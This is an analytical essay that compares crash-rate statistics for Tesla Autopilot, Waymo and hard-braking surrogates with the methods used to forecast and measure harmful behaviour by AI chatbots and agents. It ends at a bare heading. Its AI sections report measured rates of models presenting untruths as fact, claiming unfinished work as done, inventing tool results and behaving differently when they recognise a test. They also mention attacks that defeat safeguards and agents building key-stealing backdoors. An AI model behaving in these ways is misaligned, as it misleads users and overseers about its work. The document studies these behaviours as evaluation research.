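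Road type can distort a crash rate, just as conversation topic can distort a chatbot's rate of harm. Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes. From mid-2018 to early 2021, its figures implied 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, than with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tested how much of this came from where people used Autopilot. In a study that followed 25 Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven without Autopilot. Drivers in a large American study crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

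Tesla does not publish separate rates for each type of road, so Goodall had to infer them. In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas on Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is the freeway rate and the ratio of 2.01 holds for Autopilot, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

This gives about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. In the American study, 28% of miles were on freeways, and applying that mix raises the Autopilot rate to 38.6. The same calculation barely changes the rate without Autopilot, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles were already close to the national mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. The average advantage over all 11 quarters shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the adjusted rate is higher with Autopilot than without.

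The adjusted result depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. If crashes were three times as common off freeways, the adjusted rates for early 2021 would be about 51 with Autopilot and 50 without, and Autopilot's advantage would disappear. The sample of 25 cars, many of them driven around Boston, is also weak evidence for the shares of freeway driving. I conclude from the study that road type explains much of the 43% difference, and that the remaining 10% is too uncertain to interpret.

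Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if it was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash, which covers only some of these cases. An AI agent that hands the riskiest steps of a job back to a person would similarly look safer in a comparison of harm per step.

Goodall adjusted for age as well. Tesla owners were concentrated between ages 50 and 70, with few under 40. Giving them the age mix of all licensed American drivers would raise their crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment used the same ages for driving with and without Autopilot, so it hardly affects the comparison between the two. It would matter in a comparison with the general public, but Goodall could not make one. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, and the national data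 have no exact equivalent.

The comparison group can also change after publication. In January 2023, Tesla revised its old reports and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared archived copies of the reports. For the first quarter of 2021, the original crash rates without Autopilot were 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The merged rate was 101.6. Tesla also cut the Autopilot rate for that quarter from 23.9 to 21.6, after removing double-counted crashes and others that did not meet its definition. Before the revision, the Autopilot rate was 51% lower than the rate with active safety features. After it, the Autopilot rate was 79% lower than the merged rate, the only one left for comparison.

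The merged rate is puzzling because it should be close to 48.8. Most miles without Autopilot should have had active safety features, since automatic emergency braking is on by default in Teslas and a survey of cars at dealers' service departments found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. Goodall considered an unusual classification rule and missing data as explanations, but could not determine the cause without Tesla's counts of crashes and miles. AI developers that revise their categories could prevent this confusion by publishing rates under both the old and new ones for at least one period.

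### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, publishes its mileage, so outsiders can check its comparisons in more detail. It uses a form of indirect standardisation, estimating how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same miles in the same cities and comparing that with its own count. The human rates come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo also reweights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a taxi service may spend more time in busy districts than the average driver does.

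Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The rates below are for crashes with any reported injury.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
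| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| **All** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Multiplying each city's human injury-crash rate by Waymo's miles there and adding the results gives about 1,023 expected crashes. Waymo had roughly 182, a reduction of about 82%. The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so matching by city greatly affects the result. If Waymo had used the Phoenix rate for all its miles, the expected number would have been about 529 and the reduction 66%.

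Results also vary by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its summary does not separate those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. If many front-to-rear crashes happened that way, better Waymo software can prevent only some of them.

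Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark, a reduction of 55. That corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark would give 58. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the Poisson interval for a count of 3 implies a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A harder problem is that the two sides detect crashes differently. Waymo must report even minor contact, which its cars' sensors record, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. If the correction means dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it applies a national estimate to particular cities, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting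 may vary by place.

The correction for under-reporting matters even more for the number of crashes avoided. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had escaped injury, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. Without the correction, the number of avoided crashes would be about 514. The announcement called the data "unequivocal", but the data support the direction of the result more strongly than the figure of 841.

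IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study, addressed the detection problem by hand. Researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes with the automation switched off and incidents that were not crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

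Sorting the crashes by whether they were reportable determined whether Waymo looked safer than human drivers. If 22% of Waymo's own driverless crashes were reportable, its rate from the unsorted reports would have been about 5.8 crashes per million miles, which would have looked 43% worse than the human rate. AI developers risk the same error when they compare a model checked by a sensitive grader with one they know about mainly from user complaints.

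IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, which is good evidence that the company did not just choose a flattering method. The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. These city figures cover all reportable crashes and end in 2024, so they don't directly contradict Waymo's injury figures.

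The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the period of the IIHS comparison, while freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The comparison may well have understated Waymo's advantage as a result. If freeways also carried 40% of human miles, the human crash rate on other streets would be 0.78 ÷ 0.60, or 1.3 times the overall human rate, and Waymo's advantage on those streets would be larger than 68%. To prepare for freeway service, Waymo's researchers have since calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, using data from four states (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025).

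The other limit is that driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside to hurt, so their injury rate can be lower even if they crash just as often. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Empty miles can't explain the whole difference, because a pedestrian can be hurt whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. But the size of the reduction does depend on which miles are counted. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes would be about 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, and the reduction would be 64%. That figure is more relevant to a city that wants to know what happens when people switch from their own cars to taxis, since taxi rides also require empty miles.

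Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies, including Cruise, which had 50 reportable crashes. IIHS warns that reading crash reports one by one will not work for much larger fleets, and wants a national system that records both crashes and mileage in a standard form.

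Heavy trucks need their own baseline because they do far more of their driving on major highways than taxis do. With separate human crash rates for each kind of highway, a company that runs driverless trucks on only two kinds could calculate how many crashes to expect from human drivers on those two. A national average would include roads that its trucks never use. However, the rarest kinds of highway will have few crashes, so their rates will be imprecise.

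### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An AI developer can give two models the same conversation, but road researchers cannot send a different driver back through the same traffic.

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, chose a user's message at random in each, and deleted everything after it. The new model wrote the next reply. Graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share they flagged was the forecast of the new model's rate. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compared the results with the forecast. The study used 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models.

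Replaying the same conversation openings with two models removes the mix effect from the comparison, but it can't predict how the mix will change after release. If GPT-5.4 had led people to have more personal conversations, a forecast based on GPT-5.2's users would have missed the effect. The researchers measured the effect of changes in the mix by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's, and found that it mattered less than they expected.

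The method also generates only one reply per conversation, with no user response, so it can't show a new model gradually leading someone into a delusion over 40 messages. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary tests, but this may be weak evidence about harms that take a long conversation to develop.

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4 and for its predecessor, per 100,000 turns.

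| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished work it has not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
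| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In its best forecasts, the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it predicted the fall in help with violent wrongdoing almost exactly. But it also predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 actually did so two and a half times as often. The forecast for calculator hacking (passing off a calculation as a web search) was too low by a factor of 21.

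OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the deployments, with the largest errors around tenfold or more. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates how good the forecasts are because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000. Any method that separated common behaviours from rare ones would achieve a high correlation, even if it could not detect which ones were getting worse.

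### Testing the forecasts against simpler ones

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which harms will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared nine categories of disallowed content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases.

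| Cases | Simulation predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation was clearly better at predicting large changes, but there were only 13 cases, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 64% to almost 100%. Three of the hard prompts' six failures were ties, in which the prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so could not predict an increase or a decrease. For small changes, both methods were about as accurate as guessing.

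Hard prompts give poor estimates of rates in ordinary use, partly because they are so unlike it. Models can also often identify tests, and may behave better when they do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and about 99% to 100% of those from a range of standard evaluations. Test recognition should therefore cause little difference between a model's behaviour in the simulation and its behaviour with real users.

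A tougher test compares the simulation's GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours dominate that average. Without the forecast for untrue statements presented as fact, the simulation would be ahead, and without the one for misstated tool results, it would be much further behind. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that the simulation is better overall, but it isn't strong evidence that it is worse either.

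Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted the new rates more closely than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't tell before release which categories will change that much. Assuming that rates will stay the same always works well where they change little, but it can never warn of a new danger. For a release decision, I would give more weight to the simulation's record on large changes than to its average score, and use a second method to check any forecast of a large fall.

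The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation, one in the estimates from the hard prompts and one in a GPT-5.2 rate, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because they had registered their forecasts and published each version of the results, readers can see the effect of the corrections. The simulation now outperformed rate estimates from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers do not treat the final result as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

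Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, so that the openings matched exactly, the rates still differed from those in production. They estimate that without the differences between simulation and service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was a separate system for generating replies, which they have since changed, but they have not yet published new forecasts showing how much the change helps.

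The result of a simple before-and-after comparison of production rates can depend on which weeks the developer compares, because the median category varied more within one deployment than between models. For the categories that varied most, changes between models were larger than changes within a deployment. A randomised trial would avoid this dependence on timing by giving each user one of the two models during the same weeks, although some users would then use the new model before anyone knew its rates.

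### Simulating agents

Replaying is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, and tested this approach on the coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

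This simulator had a copy of the code as it was at the time, the record of the original task, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A separate model saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, about what guessing would produce. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

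This is encouraging, but matching the behavior of the same model is an easier test than forecasting the behavior of a new one. A new agent may try commands that its predecessor never used, which leaves the simulator with no record to copy. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report whether it did.

### Running the comparison from outside

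Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll measured misbehaviour rates in five OpenAI models' replies to a sample of these conversations and compared them with the rates in production.

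The forecasts from WildChat were fairly accurate given the age of the data. For the three newest models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent traffic. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehavior in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to decide between models with similar rates. Errors for individual rates can be much larger, and the range that contains 95% of the forecasts extends to errors of about elevenfold.

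Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to agents, such as inventing tool results and promising to work in the background, than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and they contain little of the long, tool-based work in which these failures arise. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. The two figures must come from different calculations, perhaps because a forecast close to zero produces an enormous ratio. The forecasts' statistical score was also significantly worse for the six, so the weakness is real, although its size is unclear.

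Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone gives the grader no evidence of uncertainty in the reasoning.

Public conversations are particularly useful for comparing companies, whose published rates rarely measure the same thing. Anthropic's rate for severe reality distortion potential is 76 per 100,000 conversations (0.076%), while OpenAI's rate for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs is 5.2 per 100,000 turns. We can infer almost nothing from this 15-fold gap about which chatbot is safer, because the definitions, units and graders all differ.

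Sheahan and Carroll removed these differences by giving the same 10,000 WildChat openings to 15 models from four companies and having GPT-5.4 judge every reply. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented scenarios. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Petri is used to test for serious failures such as deception and undermining oversight, while WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. They suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. If so, the agreement is little evidence of how the models compare on the rarest and worst failures.

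The judge may also bias the comparison, because it is an OpenAI model and scored OpenAI's models alongside those of competitors. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. Repeating the comparison with judges from the other three companies would be a better check. The researchers tested the models through the API, and the companies' chat products may rank differently because each adds its own system prompt and safety filters.

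## Where a model interaction differs from a mile or a trip

Chatbot turns and agent tasks vary in length, and each one often changes the conditions for the next. Miles differ in risk, with motorways safer than town streets, but they are all the same length, and a driver who finishes one safely usually starts the next in much the same position. Model interactions also differ from driving in who creates the danger, how widely one fault spreads, whether anybody records the injury, and how bad the worst event can be. An analyst can deal with several of these differences by dividing the data more finely, and the ability to rerun a conversation makes AI easier to measure than traffic. The lack of outcome records and the range of severity are more serious problems.

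### Turns and tasks have no fixed length

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a median length of about 45 seconds for turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months before. A rate per turn gives a 45-second turn and a 45-minute turn the same weight.

Whole sessions vary just as much. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily research work. The median session had one user request and 25 tool calls. At the 99th percentile, the counts were 137 and 1,438.

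Like model interactions, trips vary in length, so road agencies count miles. Agent work has no good equivalent of the mile. Elapsed time is the obvious candidate, but it includes the hours an agent spends waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed coding agents overnight as they built 11 features of an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, so a harm rate per hour of elapsed time would be about a quarter of the rate per hour of model activity.

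In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had to settle the same question when they measured how long Codex ran for OpenAI's employees. They counted gaps of up to 30 minutes as running time and removed longer ones, which often meant the agent was waiting for a person. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had 2.5 hours of agent time. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours in an average day, because they ran several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues suggest that active users, chats and message volume may become less informative measures of use as agents spread.

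People also step in at different points. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work per human workday. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

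A person supervising an agent may step in and prevent a severe event, so the harm rate for supervised tasks describes the agent and its supervisor together. That rate could change as users gain experience, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Developers can account for this by publishing separate rates for supervised and unsupervised work.

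### Risk that builds up during a conversation

Even turns of equal length don't carry equal risk. Sharma and colleagues grouped about 7,200 Claude conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters, and a model coded a summary of each cluster. Most clusters showed escalation, in which users sought validation, Claude gave it, and they built further beliefs on its answer, in some severe cases over dozens of exchanges. Conversations with value judgement or action distortion were mostly stable, and users asked for one verdict or script after another. A constant risk per turn is therefore a worse assumption for delusions than for moral advice. But the coding only describes how bad conversations develop and does not give the chance of harm at each turn.

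Agents can have a similar problem. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long, multi-stage tasks, found that quality problems accumulate as the work goes on.

A made-up log shows what goes wrong when an analyst assumes constant risk. It has 100,000 conversations, of which 90,000 stop after 5 turns and 10,000 run to 50.

| Position in the conversation | Turns | Harmful replies | Rate per 100,000 turns |
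|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 5 | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Turns 6 to 20 | 150,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Turns 21 to 50 | 300,000 | 60 | 20 |
| **All** | 950,000 | 71 | 7.5 |

If every turn had the same risk, equal to the overall rate, 100,000 five-turn conversations would contain about 37 harmful replies, and 100,000 fifty-turn conversations would contain about 370. At the rates in the table, they would contain 5 and 665. Wrongly assuming a constant rate affects the choice of unit and every conversion between a rate per turn and a share of conversations.

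Risk per turn can rise over a conversation, just as risk per mile can rise on a long trip as the driver tires. In both cases, the analyst can calculate a separate rate for each stage, counting only the conversations or trips that reached it. This works, but the people who reach turn 21 may have been different from the start. Comparing the first five turns of short and long conversations would show how much of the rise in risk comes from differences in who keeps going.

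Position in the conversation is also a poor guide when the risk carries over from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless unless read alongside a previous chat. ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations for a limited time and uses them when there is a serious concern. A grader that reads each conversation separately would miss such cases, and an analyst whose log has no account identifiers could not link the conversations.

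OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up within one conversation. In tests that imitated long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. As with its 2025 update, OpenAI did not publish the levels before and after, and the tests don't measure how often such conversations happen.

### One update reaches everybody

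Drivers share roads, weather and laws, but they mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a chatbot update can change the replies to every user at once. When OpenAI tested its changes on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses in cases spread over several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A bad update to a default model could affect just as many users.

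It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model update caused a change in the rate of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations Claude users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the increase to any model. A change in who gave ratings could explain it, as it could the rise in vulnerability in the same sample.

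A shared cause mainly affects the estimation step, because extra traffic stops helping after a point. Suppose a developer's model versions average 10 severe events per 100,000 turns, with a standard deviation of 5 between versions. Write the average rate per turn as μ, the standard deviation between versions as σ and the number of turns as n. If events are otherwise independent, the count for a new version has

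variance = n × μ + n² × σ²

The n × μ term comes from chance, and the n² × σ² term comes from differences between versions. In a million turns, the developer would expect 100 events, with a standard deviation of 10 from chance and 50 from differences between versions. In 100 million turns, the expected count is 10,000 and the two standard deviations are 100 and 5,000. Chance variation falls from 10% of the expected count to 1%, but variation between versions stays at 50%. A hundred times more traffic therefore makes the estimate of the current version's rate ten times more precise but barely improves a forecast of the next version's rate.

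Crashes have shared causes too. The American death rate per mile was unusually high in 2020. Every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software, so a company such as Waymo is a closer comparison for AI than human drivers are. A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to 1% of users first. On a service with 10 million turns a day, that 1% would produce 100,000 turns and about 10 severe events a day at the old rate. If the update doubled the rate, the developer would probably notice within a few days, before most users had received it.

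### Users bring much of the danger with them

The risk of a conversation depends heavily on its subject, which users usually choose. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In the conversations with value judgement distortion, users almost always asked for the verdict.

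A model resembles a road more than a driver in that people bring their own purposes and habits to it, and its design affects how often harm occurs. The traffic method still works as long as the analyst standardises the rates to one mix of subjects.

Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into the comparison with driving, because very few people drive to test whether they can make a road cause a crash. People often try to make AI models cause harm, sometimes as paid safety testers. Anthropic rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls from its API on a scale of 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for similar actions. One of the highest averages, 6.0, was for building hidden backdoors that steal access keys. The company believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations, but it cannot check. Sharma and colleagues instead screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious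 intent, so their rates leave out most successful deliberate attacks.

Including deliberate attacks can greatly change a rate. Suppose a log has a million conversations, and 1,000 of them come from people trying to break the model. The attackers obtain 100 harmful replies and everyone else receives 20. The rate is 12 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations if the attacks are included and about 2 if they are excluded. The lower figure is more useful to an ordinary user, but a developer worried about criminals needs to know how many attacks succeed. The developer should publish both rates and say how it identified the attackers. Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may work for anyone who copies it.

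### Running a conversation again

A trip happens once, but a developer can give a logged conversation to another model, as Williams and colleagues did to forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour. This makes it easier to compare models.

The advantage shrinks when risk builds up over many turns. Suppose the old model has spent 29 turns agreeing that a user's neighbours are spying on them. Giving turn 30 to a new model tests whether it would break the pattern, but the new model might never have fallen into it. Starting again from turn 1 would test that, but the user's later messages respond to what the old model said. The developer would therefore need a simulated user, who may not react as a real one would.

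Agents depend even more on what came before. At the median step in the TraceLab sessions, the model read about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 tokens of new text, then wrote 214. Zhu and colleagues warn that replaying tasks from standard coding tests captures one request in isolation and underestimates how much context accumulates in a session. In about a tenth of their sessions, the history approached the model's context limit at least once and the software replaced it with a summary, which a faithful replay would have to reproduce. Their public dataset omits the text of messages and tool results to protect privacy, so outsiders can study the sessions' length and timing but cannot rerun them.

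### Checking hard braking against crashes

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions from earlier research for a useful surrogate event: it should have similar causes to the harm it stands for, and places or people with more of one should have more of the other. Traffic researchers can test the second condition because the police record crashes independently of the cars that report hard braking.

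In *Driver Behavior Indices from Large-Scale Fleet Telematics Data as Surrogate Safety Measures*, Alrassy, Smyth and Jang compared hard brakes with collisions across the whole of New York City. About 4,500 city-owned cars and SUVs logged 10.1 million hard brakes over a year and a half in 2015 and 2016. Police recorded about 1.36 million collisions from 2012 to 2019 on the 115,289 road segments studied. The table gives the rank correlation between hard brakes per passing fleet vehicle and collisions relative to traffic. A value of 1 would mean the two measures put the segments in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

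| | Local roads | Highways |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Brooklyn | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| The Bronx | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Queens | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Staten Island | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| **Whole city** | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The citywide correlation on local roads is 0.33, which is moderate at best. Squaring it gives 0.11, so the braking ranks account for about 11% of the variation in the collision ranks. Hard braking would help a city decide which streets to inspect, but it could not replace the collision records, and it was no use on Staten Island's highways.

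Part of the explanation is that hard braking is not always dangerous. Alrassy and colleagues point out that drivers pick up speed on empty residential streets and brake sharply at the junction, where there is rarely another car to hit. Their threshold for hard braking was also low, at 0.18 g (about 1.8 metres per second squared), roughly half the threshold for the mildest class in the Milan study. Speed was an even less consistent surrogate, since higher speeds were associated with more collisions on highways but fewer on local roads.

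The fleet may not represent other drivers either. Its average speed differed from the radar average by more than 5 mph at 27% of the 770 locations the researchers compared.

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested hard braking on a larger scale with data from Android Auto, which connects phones to cars. They compared hard-braking events with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did, so it can provide information about roads where waiting for crashes would take years.

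Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after allowing for road type, ramps, lanes and bends. The relationship was much weaker in California, where the coefficient was 0.02, than in Virginia, where it was 0.23. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, doubling the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a tiny relationship can be. The paper calls the relationship "strong and direct" in both states, which is hard to reconcile with the Californian figure. The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from the previous decade, so the study can only detect dangers that last for years, such as a badly designed junction.

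A more specific surrogate may work better. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hard braking with four and a half years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with those crashes. Drivers who brake hard that far back may have met an unexpected queue, while those who brake hard at the line may just be reacting to the light changing.

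Some traffic studies don't make this check. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) predicts hotspots of risky driving from the records of more than 700,000 vehicles, but its data describe driving behaviour, not verified crashes. Researchers could still compare its hotspots with crash reports, whereas AI developers have no comparable register of people harmed after talking to a chatbot.

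### Signs that harm followed

The nearest substitute is evidence within the conversation. When Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, they had a model look for signs that the harm had happened. For reality distortion, the signs included a user saying that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, or acting on a false belief by ending a relationship or confronting somebody. For action distortion, a typical sign was regret after sending a message Claude had drafted.

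Signs of reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of all conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), and signs of action distortion appeared in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). The researchers found no signs of value judgement distortion. In the sample of about 1.5 million conversations, these rates amount to roughly 720 and 270 cases. The 720 are about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and the 270 are about 2% of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential.

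Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds. A user may act on bad advice a week later and never mention it to Claude. Somebody who still believes a false story won't express regret about it, and most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of doubting them. The absence of signs for value judgement distortion is weak evidence because people may not notice that their values have shifted.

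Grading errors could make the published rate too high. If the grading model wrongly flagged signs of harm in 5% of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, those errors would account for half of the 0.048%. The true rate is still likely to be higher than the published one, because so much harm would go unseen. The intervals cover only chance variation from sampling, so they don't account for unseen harm or grading errors.

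The figures also can't validate disempowerment potential as a surrogate in the way that crash records can validate hard braking. Hard braking and crashes come from separate sources, car sensors and police reports, whereas here the same transcript supplies both the surrogate and the outcome, and a model from the same company grades both. When a user talks at length about their beliefs, the grader has more material for each, so the two grades could rise together even if the surrogate and the outcome were actually unrelated.

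Crash records are incomplete too, as Alrassy and colleagues acknowledge, but NHTSA has estimated how many injury crashes go unreported. For harm that follows a conversation, nobody knows whether the logs reveal half of the cases or one in a hundred. Harm from agents is easier to check, because a deleted database or a mistaken payment leaves a record in somebody else's system. For chatbots, a developer could ask a random sample of consenting users some weeks later what they did with the advice. Until somebody does this, published rates of severe conversations measure how models and users behave, and the number of people harmed remains unknown.

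### When one event outweighs all the others

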